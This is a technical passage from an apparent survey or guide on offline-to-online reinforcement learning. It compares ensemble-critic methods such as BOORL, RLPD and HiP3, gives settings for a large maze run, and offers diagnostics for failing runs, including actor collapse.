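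They also simulated a bandit with ten arms, 1,000 offline pulls spread evenly and 100,000 online steps. Thompson sampling performed as well as the lower-bound strategy early on and the upper-bound strategy later. Several schedules moved from the lower to the upper bound, some gradually and others in one jump. Regret rose suddenly in all of them when the uncertainty term first changed from negative to positive, probably because the pessimistic phase only postpones exploration, which the agent then has to do at the switch. The result is evidence against schedules based on elapsed time, but it may not carry over to agents with a critic, whose values can generalise between actions.

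### How BOORL works

BOORL approximates the belief with five agents, each with its own actor and critic:

1. Draw a stored bootstrap mask for each agent with a keep-probability of 0.9.
2. Train each agent offline on its own masked dataset, using TD3+BC for locomotion or IQL for AntMaze.
3. At every online step, let each actor propose an action $a_i$ and its own critic rate it.
4. Choose agent $i$ with probability

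$$p_i = \frac{\exp Q_i(s, a_i)}{\sum_j \exp Q_j(s, a_j)},$$

and execute its action.

5. Store the transition, draw half of each batch from the offline data and half from the new data, and train all five agents without the offline restraint. New results change the critics' values and therefore the probabilities.

Step 4 differs from true Thompson sampling, which would pick each of five equally plausible agents equally often. The softmax favours the agent with the highest estimate, which may be the one that overestimates most. The softmax probabilities also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the estimates for three agents' actions are 10, 9 and 8, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If all rewards were ten times as large, the first agent would act more than 99.99% of the time and exploration would nearly stop. BOORL also draws a new agent at each step, whereas bootstrapped DQN follows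 one head for a whole episode and can carry out a longer plan.

The table gives average scores before and after 200,000 online steps, computed from the results that Hu and colleagues report for each dataset. RLPD has only a final score because it starts without pretraining.

| Method | Locomotion, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PEX | 67.2 → 81.4 | 63.5 → 82.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.6 → 81.4 | 57.0 → 82.8 |
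| BOORL | 66.9 → 102.9 | 64.0 → 90.3 |
| RLPD | 94.0 | 91.4 |

BOORL gained 698 points in total across all 21 datasets, and Cal-QL gained 392. About 70% of BOORL's lead comes from the three random locomotion datasets, where the pretrained policy has little performance to lose through free exploration. In AntMaze, the two methods gained almost the same amount. One of BOORL's large gains may also be unreliable. Hu and colleagues report a score of 93.6 on walker2d-random after 200,000 steps, while Guo and colleagues measured 6.4 for BOORL on the same dataset within 100,000 steps.

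The ablations support using several agents more clearly than they support the masks. On nine locomotion datasets, BOORL averaged 100.0, or 97.9 without offline data in the online phase. An ordinary switch from TD3+BC to TD3, with half-offline batches but no ensemble, averaged 80.2. BOORL with one agent did worse than the full method. Changing the masks' keep-probability, however, made little difference, as in bootstrapped DQN. If masks were the main source of useful variety, stronger masks should have changed the result. The agents' different starting weights and targets may provide enough variety on their own.

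### RLPD without pretraining

RLPD, the method of Ball and colleagues, avoids the switch altogether by learning online from the start:

1. Start with a random actor, ten random critics with layer normalisation, and an empty buffer for new data.
2. Take a step in the environment and store the transition.
3. Make 20 critic updates. Each uses 128 offline and 128 new transitions.
4. In each update, train all ten critics towards one shared target computed from a random set $\mathcal{Z}$ of one or two critics,

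$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i\in\mathcal{Z}} Q_i(s', a').$$

5. Update the actor once, using the mean of all ten critics.

The target is mildly pessimistic when $\mathcal{Z}$ contains two critics, but using only one removes the penalty because the target then equals the ensemble mean on average. RLPD does not reward disagreement between critics. Its actor explores through SAC's entropy bonus and can try unseen actions because no term constrains it to actions in the dataset.

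Ball and colleagues found that the best settings differ between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Critics in the minimum | Entropy bonus in the target | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Adroit | 2 | No | 3 |
| AntMaze | 1 | No | 3 |
| Locomotion from images | 1 | No | 2 |

Minimum clipping lowered performance on antmaze-large-diverse and on Humanoid Walk, a task in which the agent sees only images. The second result surprised the researchers, given how common clipping is. In the maze, the cause may be that the values are so small. A reward of 1 that is 400 steps away is worth only 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, whereas a penalty of 0.001 in every target lowers estimates by up to 0.1. They recommend starting with the minimum of two critics and, if learning is poor, testing a single critic before changing anything else.

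Ten critics did better than two on the image tasks. The target there used only one critic at a time, so the larger ensemble helped without adding pessimism. Ensembles also regularised the critic better than weight decay in every group of tasks, and better than dropout on sparse-reward tasks, though dropout did well on walker2d-medium.

Using half offline and half online data in each batch also matters. When Ball and colleagues instead filled the buffer with a large, mediocre locomotion dataset and sampled uniformly, early learning improved but later progress stalled, probably because too few batches contained recent behaviour. This may explain why ENOTO learned faster without offline data while BOORL benefited slightly from it. RLPD was not very sensitive to the exact share of offline data, but a low share is riskier for a pretrained agent. In tests by Hu and colleagues, raising it from 15%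 to 50% reduced the initial performance drop from 20.8 points to 4.9 on hopper-medium and from 40.1 to 21.2 on walker2d-medium.

RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods across 21 benchmark tasks with ten seeds each, often after about 10,000 online steps. It still goes through a period of incompetent behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a robot.

### Choosing when to loosen

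The length of the online phase affects how much optimism is worthwhile. For bandits with offline data, *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) describes choosing actions by their lower confidence bound as suitable for a short deployment and by their upper bound as preferable for a long one. Using the upper bound leads to too much exploration at first, and a short deployment ends before the benefits make up for it.

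A schedule can also differ between states. During offline training, *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) learns a coefficient for each state that sets how strongly to restrain the policy there. Online, it freezes the network that produces these coefficients and reduces its outputs linearly. The policy therefore starts with more freedom in states where the critic already seemed trustworthy.

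Critic disagreement can replace a fixed schedule for loosening the restraint on an agent. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes a learned policy with one that imitates the dataset, and relies less on imitation as the variance between critics falls. In its experiments, the share of imitation declined as online data arrived, which helped to limit the initial drop in performance. This rule loosens the restraint only where the agent has already gathered data, so it does not by itself make the agent explore.

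Other methods learn the multiplier during online training. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes TOP, which treats the choice between a penalty of one standard deviation and no penalty as a bandit problem and favours whichever setting earns more reward. TOP applies the same setting to the critic target and the actor. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* learns a separate multiplier for each, so the targets can stay pessimistic while the actor explores. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that TOP becomes less effective as the number of settings grows, and that methods which tune pessimism on the critic's own outputs can overfit. Its method sets aside some new transitions and uses them only to adjust the pessimism.

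More pessimism does not always improve fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025), increasing the ensemble to ten critics hurt performance when the target used their minimum, but not when it used their median. The median target still gave lower value estimates with ten critics than with one or two, so ensemble size and the rule for combining the critics have to be judged together.

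### Optimism for changed tasks

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) tested whether the right balance between optimism and pessimism depends on the online task. It trained an ensemble of networks to predict rewards and next states. Its optimistic policy maximised the predicted return, and its pessimistic policy kept to states and actions where the predictions were least uncertain. It then fine-tuned each policy for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different reward weights.

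| Dataset | Original task, optimistic | Original task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| hopper-random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The reversal fits *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), which describes optimism as leaving the data distribution and pessimism as staying within it. Staying close to the data helps only while the data still match the task. Some of the variation may be chance, since the optimistic policies scored higher on the changed task than on the original in three of four cases, although the changes were meant to make it harder. The study measures uncertainty as the largest noise level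 that any of its models predicts, not as disagreement between critics. This measure can reflect randomness in the environment as well as missing data.

The proposed method, HiP3, postpones the choice of balance until the online stage. Offline, it builds a pool of 100 policies with different balances. It then keeps the five that do best in a trial run on the online task, and a contextual bandit selects one of them at each step based on the current state. On the original tasks, HiP3 averaged 88.6 over 12 datasets, compared with 65.7 for Cal-QL and 71.9 for MBPO, a model-based method that learns from scratch. On the changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 77.3, Cal-QL 44.3 and MBPO 59.4. MBPO's lead over Cal-QL suggests that the learned model accounts for part of HiP3's advantage.

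The trial runs can take up to 500 steps per policy, or 50,000 in total, and the 100,000-step budget excludes them. When the researchers ranked the policies from offline data instead, the average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4, so the trial runs are not the main source of the gain. The bandit learns from the immediate reward, so it would have little to learn from in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. HiP3's performance also still drops at the start. Over 24 runs, the median time to recover was 12,000 steps and the longest was 38,000.

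### Keeping a bonus within limits

An actor trained directly on an upper confidence bound tends towards the actions on which the critics disagree most. When actions are continuous, these are often at the edge of the allowed range, far from any useful action. Methods that use a bonus therefore limit which actions it can lead the actor to choose.

One way to loosen pessimism is to train two actors. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) explains that a pessimistic actor explores poorly because, at a false peak of the lower bound on value, its actions become less varied until it stops trying alternatives. Using an upper bound encourages it to try other actions. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) keeps a pessimistic actor and builds an optimistic one by shifting the pessimistic actor's mean and rescaling its standard deviation. It reports that keeping the two actors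 close together is crucial to performance.

Another way is to let the pretrained policy propose the candidates. Luo, Sun and Song (2026), in *DF-ExpEnse*, fine-tune robots with a pretrained diffusion policy. At each step they draw three actions, one of them from the unchanged original policy, and execute the one with the highest value of

$$\min_i Q_i(s,a) + 0.5\,\sigma(s,a).$$

On its own this score is still pessimistic. In the five-critic example, it is 6.1 for the unseen action and 7.6 for the seen one. With ten critics, it typically lies about 1.1 standard deviations below their mean. The method becomes more exploratory because it standardises both terms across the candidates of four robots acting in parallel. How much one robot explores therefore depends on the other robots' candidates. If the minimum varies ten times as much as the disagreement across all the candidates, the effective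 weight on disagreement rises from 0.5 to 5, and the unseen action scores 24.7 against 8.7 for the seen one.

On most manipulation and locomotion tasks, DF-ExpEnse learned in fewer steps than the method it extends, with three seeds per task. Always taking the candidate action with the highest minimum value across the critics did worse on manipulation than not selecting at all, perhaps because it kept reinforcing the critics' early mistakes. On a can-moving task, two critics were clearly too few, while five did about as well as ten. Luo and colleagues switch the selection off when they evaluate a policy. Any run with an exploration bonus needs separate evaluations without the bonus, because returns during exploration can understate what the policy has learned.

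### When disagreement is a poor guide

Exploring by disagreement wastes steps when more data cannot reduce the disagreement between critics. If noisy rewards keep their estimates apart, the bonus keeps leading the agent to repeat the same action. A practical sign of this problem is disagreement that stays high for an action the agent has already tried many times.

It also misses mistakes that the critics share. If all five critics estimate an action's value at 5 when it is really 11, no bonus leads the agent to try it. Narrow data make shared mistakes more likely. On Hopper datasets with expert behaviour, *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found its critics overconfident outside the data, which made their variance a less useful measure of uncertainty. The agent can still try such an action through random variation in its policy's actions.

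Exploration may have little left to discover when the offline data already come from an expert. On hopper-expert, BOORL's score began at 111.5 and ended at 109.2, so 200,000 online steps did not improve it. In such cases, the ensemble mean or a small penalty for disagreement is a better choice, especially if the online phase is short.

The bonus is most dangerous where a bad action does lasting damage. The unseen action in the example might be a new way to grip an object or a movement that breaks the gripper, and the estimates would have the same spread either way. Where such damage is possible, the system needs hard limits on actions, set independently of the ensemble, and the operator needs the pretrained policy as a fallback.

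## Choosing safeguards for a dataset and diagnosing a failing run

An offline-to-online run can carry over the pretrained actor and critic, the dataset, or any combination of the three. This choice comes before the ensemble settings, because a penalty or clipping may not be enough to correct a critic that starts online learning with unsuitable values.

### Whether to carry the critic over

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky et al., 2026) compared pairs of runs that started from the same pretrained policy, one with a critic trained on the offline data and the other with a random critic. The six tasks came from OGBench and Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. Pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared as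 training continued. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 20 did not change the result.

Their explanation is that offline training teaches the critic the value of the pretrained policy, while fine-tuning needs the value of a better one. To test this, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success and fitted a critic to it. They then measured how often critics preferred an action from a successful reinforcement learning agent to one from the pretrained policy. The offline critic's preferences were close to those of critics trained online, but not the same. Three ways of maximising value offline did not eliminate the difference.

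A second problem is that a single policy produces very similar actions in a given state. A critic trained on them learns how good the state is but hardly distinguishes between actions. Dong and colleagues propose initialization via policy ensemble (IPE), which trains several policies on the same data and runs all of them to fill the online buffer. It performed 1.26 times as well on average as ordinary critic pretraining. More policies generally helped when the total number of episodes was held fixed, and five did best. IPE ensembles the policies to vary the data, so it can be combined with a critic ensemble.

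The setting favours a random critic in several ways. The datasets held only 10 to 100 demonstrations, which contain little information about bad actions. Half of each online batch still came from offline data, so the random critic also learned from the demonstrations. In the main experiments, the actor could only choose among the pretrained policy's actions and small edits of them, which limited the harm from early mistakes. Each result averages three seeds. IPE needs 20 to 200 extra episodes per task.

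*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* extends the finding to larger datasets. Its method pretrains the actor by imitation alone, then trains a fresh critic on the offline data for 0.5% of all training steps before going online. Across four base methods, this matched or beat the usual procedure on five OGBench domains. On a button puzzle, one method's success rate rose from under 40% to about 70%. On Robomimic, most differences were small. The usual procedure also trains the actor on the critic's estimates, so some of the gain may come from starting with a purely imitative actor rather than from the fresh critic.

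Other results support keeping the critic. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues described earlier, copying it clearly helped in AntMaze, where the data are broad. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found that common offline-to-online methods perform very poorly when they inherit only the actor, although its own method recovers from the initial drop. *SMAC* (2026) changes offline training so that the critic transfers better, by matching the critic's slope with respect to the action to an estimate of how the log-density of recorded actions changes. This relation holds for an optimal SAC agent. In its tests, more data alone did not stop online training from quickly undoing the agents' pretraining, even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy.

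A pretrained critic is most worth keeping when the data contain both good and bad actions and the actor was trained with that critic. For an actor trained by imitation on a few demonstrations, a fresh critic with a short warm-up is a reasonable default. When the choice is unclear, two short runs from the same actor, one with each critic, can settle it.

### When offline training helps an online agent

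In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) asked whether an agent that starts without a dataset benefits from offline training on its own experience. They ran SAC in 12 environments and then trained IQL on all the data SAC had collected. On their scale, 100 is SAC's score after 1.5 million steps.

| Environment | SAC | IQL on SAC's data |
|---|---|---|
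| Kitchen, mixed | 114 | 407 |
| Hammer (Adroit) | 39 | 180 |
| Hopper | 115 | 108 |
| Walker2d | 96 | 83 |

Offline training helped most where SAC was unstable or rewards were sparse. In a version of Walker2d modified to deliver rewards only every 30 steps, IQL raised the score from 21 to 43. Part of the benefit came from testing saved policies in the environment and keeping the best. On one Kitchen task, IQL scored 750 with this selection and 383 without it.

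Fine-tuning after the offline phase usually lowered performance. IQL fine-tuning reduced the average score in nearly every case, for example from 407 to 186 on the mixed Kitchen task. On Hopper, performance first dropped sharply and exceeded its starting level only when the researchers extended fine-tuning from about 450,000 steps to a million. A project with little time for online training may do better to deploy the offline policy unchanged.

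Su and colleagues also found that two datasets with the same average return can differ greatly in usefulness. Cal-QL scored 54 on Hopper data from SAC's training history, but 103 on D4RL's medium dataset, which has almost the same average return. Returns in the SAC data varied much more, with a few very good episodes that Cal-QL apparently could not exploit.

### When to keep the offline data

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests comparing the average return of the pretrained policy with that of the dataset and preserving whichever is better. If the policy is better, this means starting from it and collecting warm-up data with it frozen, or keeping its offline penalty. If the dataset is better, it means continuing to replay the data, possibly with newly initialised networks. If they are about equal, either approach should work.

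The study tested the rule on 21 datasets with three pretraining methods, which gives 63 cases with ten seeds each.

| Better at the start | Cases | Rule correct | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | n/a |
| Dataset | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule was right in 45 cases, while always favouring the pretrained policy would have been right in 27. Comparing the policy and dataset using the critic's estimates gave the opposite of the observed result in 30% of cases, so the comparison needs real returns. The rule's recommendation for the same dataset can also change with the pretraining method. On kitchen-partial, where the dataset averages 59, Cal-QL's policy scored 76 and ReBRAC's scored 13.

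On average, wrongly dropping the offline data hurt performance more than wrongly keeping it. Where the policy was better than the dataset, a warm-up improved on the starting level by an average of 47 points after 500,000 steps, and replaying offline data improved on it by 42. Where the dataset was better, the warm-up ended 18 points below the dataset's level, while replay ended 2 points above it and replay with new networks ended 10 above. Results varied widely, but these averages suggest keeping the data when in doubt.

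How a run samples the old data also matters. Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, weight each episode $\tau$ by how likely the current policy is to choose its actions:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda|\tau|}\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

If the average log-probability is −1 in one episode and −3 in another, $\lambda = 0.5$ makes transitions from the first episode 55 times as likely to be drawn, while $\lambda = 5$ makes them only 1.5 times as likely. The method also clips the log-probabilities, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate the sampling. The next table shows final scores averaged over three base methods.

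| Data | Pooled, uniform | Half old, half new | Best old episodes only | Weighted by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 18.8 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 32.0 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 75.4 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 86.6 |
| Locomotion, medium | 70.3 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 86.7 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 100.3 |
| AntMaze | 78.6 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 88.2 |

The half-and-half split needs no tuning and was never much worse than pooling. Weighting by the policy did best in every group and helped most with poor data. The comparison used four seeds.

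### What robot experiments add

On a robot, a temporary drop in performance can cause damage. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The agents were pretrained in simulators rather than on fixed datasets, so the switch to online training changed the dynamics as well as the data. Training could become unstable when it used only new data, had no warm start, or updated the actor after every critic update. The paper recommends keeping earlier data or collecting warm-up data, slowing the actor's updates, and restoring the optimiser and target networks along with the weights.

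Their analysis explains why slowing the actor helps. If the critic starts a round of updates with error $e$ and each update leaves at most a fraction $q < 1$ of it, then after $M$ updates the actor's step is wrong by at most

$$\beta_\pi\,\lVert C\rVert\, q^M\,\lVert e\rVert,$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the actor's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly the critic affects the actor's gradient. With $q = 0.9$, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 leave 12%. The bound holds only near a solution that the critic is already approaching.

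In a simulated race-car run, As and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with realised returns. While ordinary SAC deteriorated, its critic overestimated a growing share of the new data. They call this a downward spiral, but Zhou and colleagues used that term for values that sink too low.

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, compared two ways of improving an imitation policy on a real arm. Their method, Q2RL, runs the policy for some episodes to estimate state values $V(s)$, then derives a critic from the policy's own probabilities:

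$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot\mid s)],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy. A frozen copy of this critic rates the imitation policy's action, a trainable copy rates the new actor's action, and the robot executes the one with the higher rating. The alternative, IBRL, chooses between the two policies with one randomly initialised critic.

On peg insertion, Q2RL and IBRL both succeeded in all 20 trials when IBRL had demonstrations in its buffer, but IBRL never succeeded without them. On pipe assembly and a sorting task, IBRL failed even with demonstrations, while Q2RL reached 3.75 times the original policy's success rate on pipe assembly and twice its rate on sorting. IBRL also twice pressed so hard on the board that the robot shut down with a fault.

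In simulation, Q2RL did about as well with a randomly initialised trainable critic as with a pretrained one, as long as the frozen critic remained. These results therefore do not establish that the trainable critic needs pretraining. Dodeja and colleagues kept the pretrained initialisation because it makes early behaviour safer. The main lesson is to keep a fallback that an untrained critic cannot override too easily.

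### Starting settings by dataset type

In this table, E means that experiments on similar data support the setting, and J means that it is a judgement.

| Data | Critics | Penalty | Range clipping | Layer normalisation | Offline data online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, mixed quality | 10 (E) | Minimum of all ten offline, average pair minimum online (E) | Loose limits from known rewards (J) | Yes (J) | Half of each batch, or weighted by policy (E) |
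| Narrow, expert | 10 (J) | CQL-style term offline (E), minimum of a random pair online (J) | Limits from known rewards (J) | Yes (E) | Half of each batch (E) |
| Sparse reward | 10 or more (E) | In the actor objective offline, none in the target (E) | Nearly exact interval (J) | Yes (E) | Half of each batch (E) |
| Images | 10 (E) | One random critic in the target (E) | Limits from known rewards (J) | Yes (J) | Half of each batch (J) |

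The evidence for the broad-data row comes mainly from ENOTO and from Song and colleagues. The narrow row is based on the CQL-style term in MSG, RLPD's test with 22 demonstrations, and the three-regimes study. MSG, RLPD and the normalised Diffusion-QL agent support the sparse row. The image row is based on a few RLPD tasks, and its penalty entry on only one. All the range-clipping entries are judgements because the experiments described earlier did not compare clipping rules across an offline-to-online switch.

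Many datasets fit two rows of the table. For example, demonstrations of a sparse-reward task fit both the narrow and sparse rows. The CQL-style term from the narrow row suits the offline phase, and the unpenalised target from the sparse row suits the online phase.

### A complete run on a large maze

About 105 of the 999 episodes in the D4RL dataset antmaze-large-play reach the goal. The plan below combines settings from several methods, so it is an untested starting point.

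| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 at the goal, which ends the episode, otherwise 0 | All true values lie between 0 and 1 |
| Discount | 0.999 | A goal 400 steps away is worth 0.67 instead of 0.02 |
| Critics | 10 separate networks, three layers of 256 units, layer normalisation | Shared layers failed in AntMaze, and normalisation limits runaway values |
| Bootstrap masks | None | At $p = 0.5$ each critic would miss about half of the 105 rewards |
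| Critic targets | Independent, without penalty or entropy bonus | A penalty of 0.001 per step would remove about half the value 400 steps from the goal |
| Range clipping | Next-state estimates to [−0.1, 1.1] | The margin avoids cutting off noise on only one side of 0 or 1 |
| Actor objective offline | Mean minus 4 standard deviations | The lower of MSG's usual multipliers |
| CQL-style term | None at first | Add it if the critics agree on values that are too high |
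| Offline training | 1 million updates, batches of 256 | The three-regimes study used as many updates on mazes |
| Warm-up | At least 5,000 steps and five successes, at most 25,000 steps | The critic needs examples of the new reward |
| Online batches | Half offline, half new | Dropping useful data costs more than keeping useless data |
| Updates per step | 4 for the critics, 1 for the actor | The critics can adjust before the actor moves far |
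| Penalty multiplier online | From 4 to 0 over 50,000 steps | Most of the run remains for trying new actions |
| Online budget | 300,000 steps, five seeds | Results on this dataset vary widely between seeds |

Running the actor for 100 episodes after offline training gives a success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare with the dataset's 10.5%. If the actor succeeds 40% of the time, the policy is better than the data, so it and its critics should be kept. If it almost never succeeds, the three-regimes rule favours training new networks on both offline and online data, as in RLPD.

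The next step is to compare the critics' estimates with realised returns. A policy that reaches the goal in 40% of episodes after about 500 steps has a starting value of about $0.4 \times 0.999^{500} = 0.24$. An average estimate of 0.3 is close enough to proceed, but if it is 0.9, another offline run with the CQL-style term is needed. With a discount of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value, so the test episodes should run to 3,000 steps if the critics treat the time limit as an interruption.

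The next step is to collect the warm-up data with the actor frozen. Failed episodes take 1,000 steps, so 5,000 steps contain about six episodes, of which only two or three succeed. Reaching five successes takes about 10,000 steps.

Once updates begin, we recommend testing the actor every 5,000 steps without exploration noise. Some initial drop in performance is normal, and the slowest recovery in the HiP3 experiments took 38,000 steps. If success is still below 40% after 50,000 steps, we suggest stopping the run, returning to the pretrained checkpoint and looking for the cause in the logs.

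A good final step is to test the last three checkpoints for 100 episodes each and keep the best. Its score will be slightly inflated because it was chosen for being the highest. If all three checkpoints really succeed 85% of the time, the highest score will average about 88%, so the final figure should come from new episodes.

### What to log

Before going online, set aside a few thousand offline transitions that no network trains on. At each evaluation, record:

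- **Estimated against realised return.** Repeat the earlier test on states and actions from new episodes, and keep the whole distribution of errors as well as the average.
- **Disagreement.** In the held-out states, compare the standard deviation of the critics on the recorded action with that on the actor's own action.
- **Targets at a bound.** Count the share clipped at the ceiling and at the floor separately. In the maze run, many may touch the floor early on, because new networks start with outputs near zero.
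- **TD error on old and new data.** In the three-regimes study, a representative run with a warm-up and no offline data had a squared error above 1,000 on old data when the dataset was better than the policy. When the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge. These levels depend on the reward scale, so the trend is more informative.
- **Similarity of critic gradients.** Record the average cosine similarity over all pairs of critics, and that of the least similar pair.

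Some combinations of log entries suggest a cause, though no single entry is enough to identify one. The pairings below are inferences from the experiments described so far. It is safer to change one setting at a time and repeat the run with another seed before trusting the result.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates far above returns, high disagreement on the actor's actions | The penalty is too weak | Raise the multiplier in the actor objective |
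| Estimates far above returns, low disagreement | The critics share an error | Add a CQL-style term |
| Estimates too high, even the least similar gradients almost parallel | The ensemble acts like a single critic | Use separate networks and independent targets, then try EDAC's loss |
| Estimates fall below returns just after the switch | Inherited pessimism is spreading | Remove the conservative penalty and lengthen the warm-up |
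| TD error rises on old data but not on new, and success falls | The critic is losing knowledge that the actor still needs | Put offline data back into half of each batch |
| TD error rises on old data, but success improves | The agent no longer visits those states | Leave the run alone |
| Many targets at the ceiling, returns far below it | Clipping is hiding divergence | Add layer normalisation or make fewer updates per step |
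| Many targets at the ceiling, returns close to it | The ceiling may be too low | Recalculate it from the rewards |
| Accurate estimates, but no improvement | The actor is not trying better actions | Lower the penalty, then test a small exploration bonus |

A rising return can also be misleading. Dodeja and colleagues saw WSRL reach the highest success rate on a simulated door-opening task, but videos showed it exploiting the simulator with movements that would be impossible on a real robot. Watching a few episodes helps catch this, since the critic may be entirely accurate in such a case.

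### When the actor fails first

Some collapses begin in the actor. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that discard the offline data when they switch to online training. Each has a flow policy that imitates the data and a critic that guides the choice of action. In IFQL, one such agent, the flow policy proposes several actions and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest.

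During offline training, behaviour cloning keeps the flow policy close to the dataset. After the switch to online training, the same loss trains it to imitate the agent's own recent choices. Suppose the policy proposes going left and going right equally often, and the critic scores going right slightly higher. At least one of eight proposals will be to go right 99.6% of the time, so the agent nearly always goes right. The new buffer then contains almost no left turns, and cloning removes them from the policy. If further training corrects the critic so that it rates going left higher, the agent still can't go left, because the policy no longer proposes it.

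Across seven OGBench domains with 35 tasks and three seeds each, performance often collapsed when cloning continued on new data alone. Freezing the flow policy while the critic kept learning prevented this and often came close to the results with retained data. The same happened with human demonstrations from Robomimic. Neither varying the cloning loss weight between a tenth and ten times its default nor clearing the optimiser's state prevented the collapse. A warm-up of 25,000 steps did, but freezing the policy gave better results.

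The collapse starves the critic of varied data, so a late look at the logs may show a bad critic in both kinds of failure. The order of events is more informative:

| Sign | Actor fails first | Critic fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy's error on held-out actions | Jumps within the first 100,000 steps | Stays low at first |
| Variety of proposed actions in one state | Falls early | Remains until the policy changes |
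| Estimates against returns | May look sound at first | Diverge early |
| Gap between estimates for good and bad episodes | Shrinks after variety falls | May shrink or reverse first |

The left column is based on measurements by Islam and colleagues, who also found that the number of independent features in the flow network fell. The right column is an inference from the critic failures described earlier.

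For agents such as IFQL, a swap test can separate failures caused by the cloned policy from those caused by the critic. The original pretrained policy proposes actions, and the current critic chooses among them. If the success rate recovers, the cloned policy was the problem. If it does not, the next step is to choose among the same proposals at random. If random choice does better than the critic, the critic is ranking actions badly.

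If the actor is causing the failure, the first remedy is to freeze the cloned policy, preferably from the start. On a two-cube task, success after a million online steps was 85% with immediate freezing, 71% when cloning stopped after 200,000 steps, and 40% when it never stopped. Another option is to keep the offline data in the cloning loss, if they are still available. In FQL, a separate fast actor learns from the flow policy, and this learning has to continue because performance fell to zero without it.

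Freezing the policy works only if the original policy can represent several good actions in the same state. When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's flow policy with a Gaussian one, the agent stopped improving. ReBRAC, which also has a simple actor, collapsed with or without cloning. A frozen policy may also need further training if the environment becomes very different from the one in the data.
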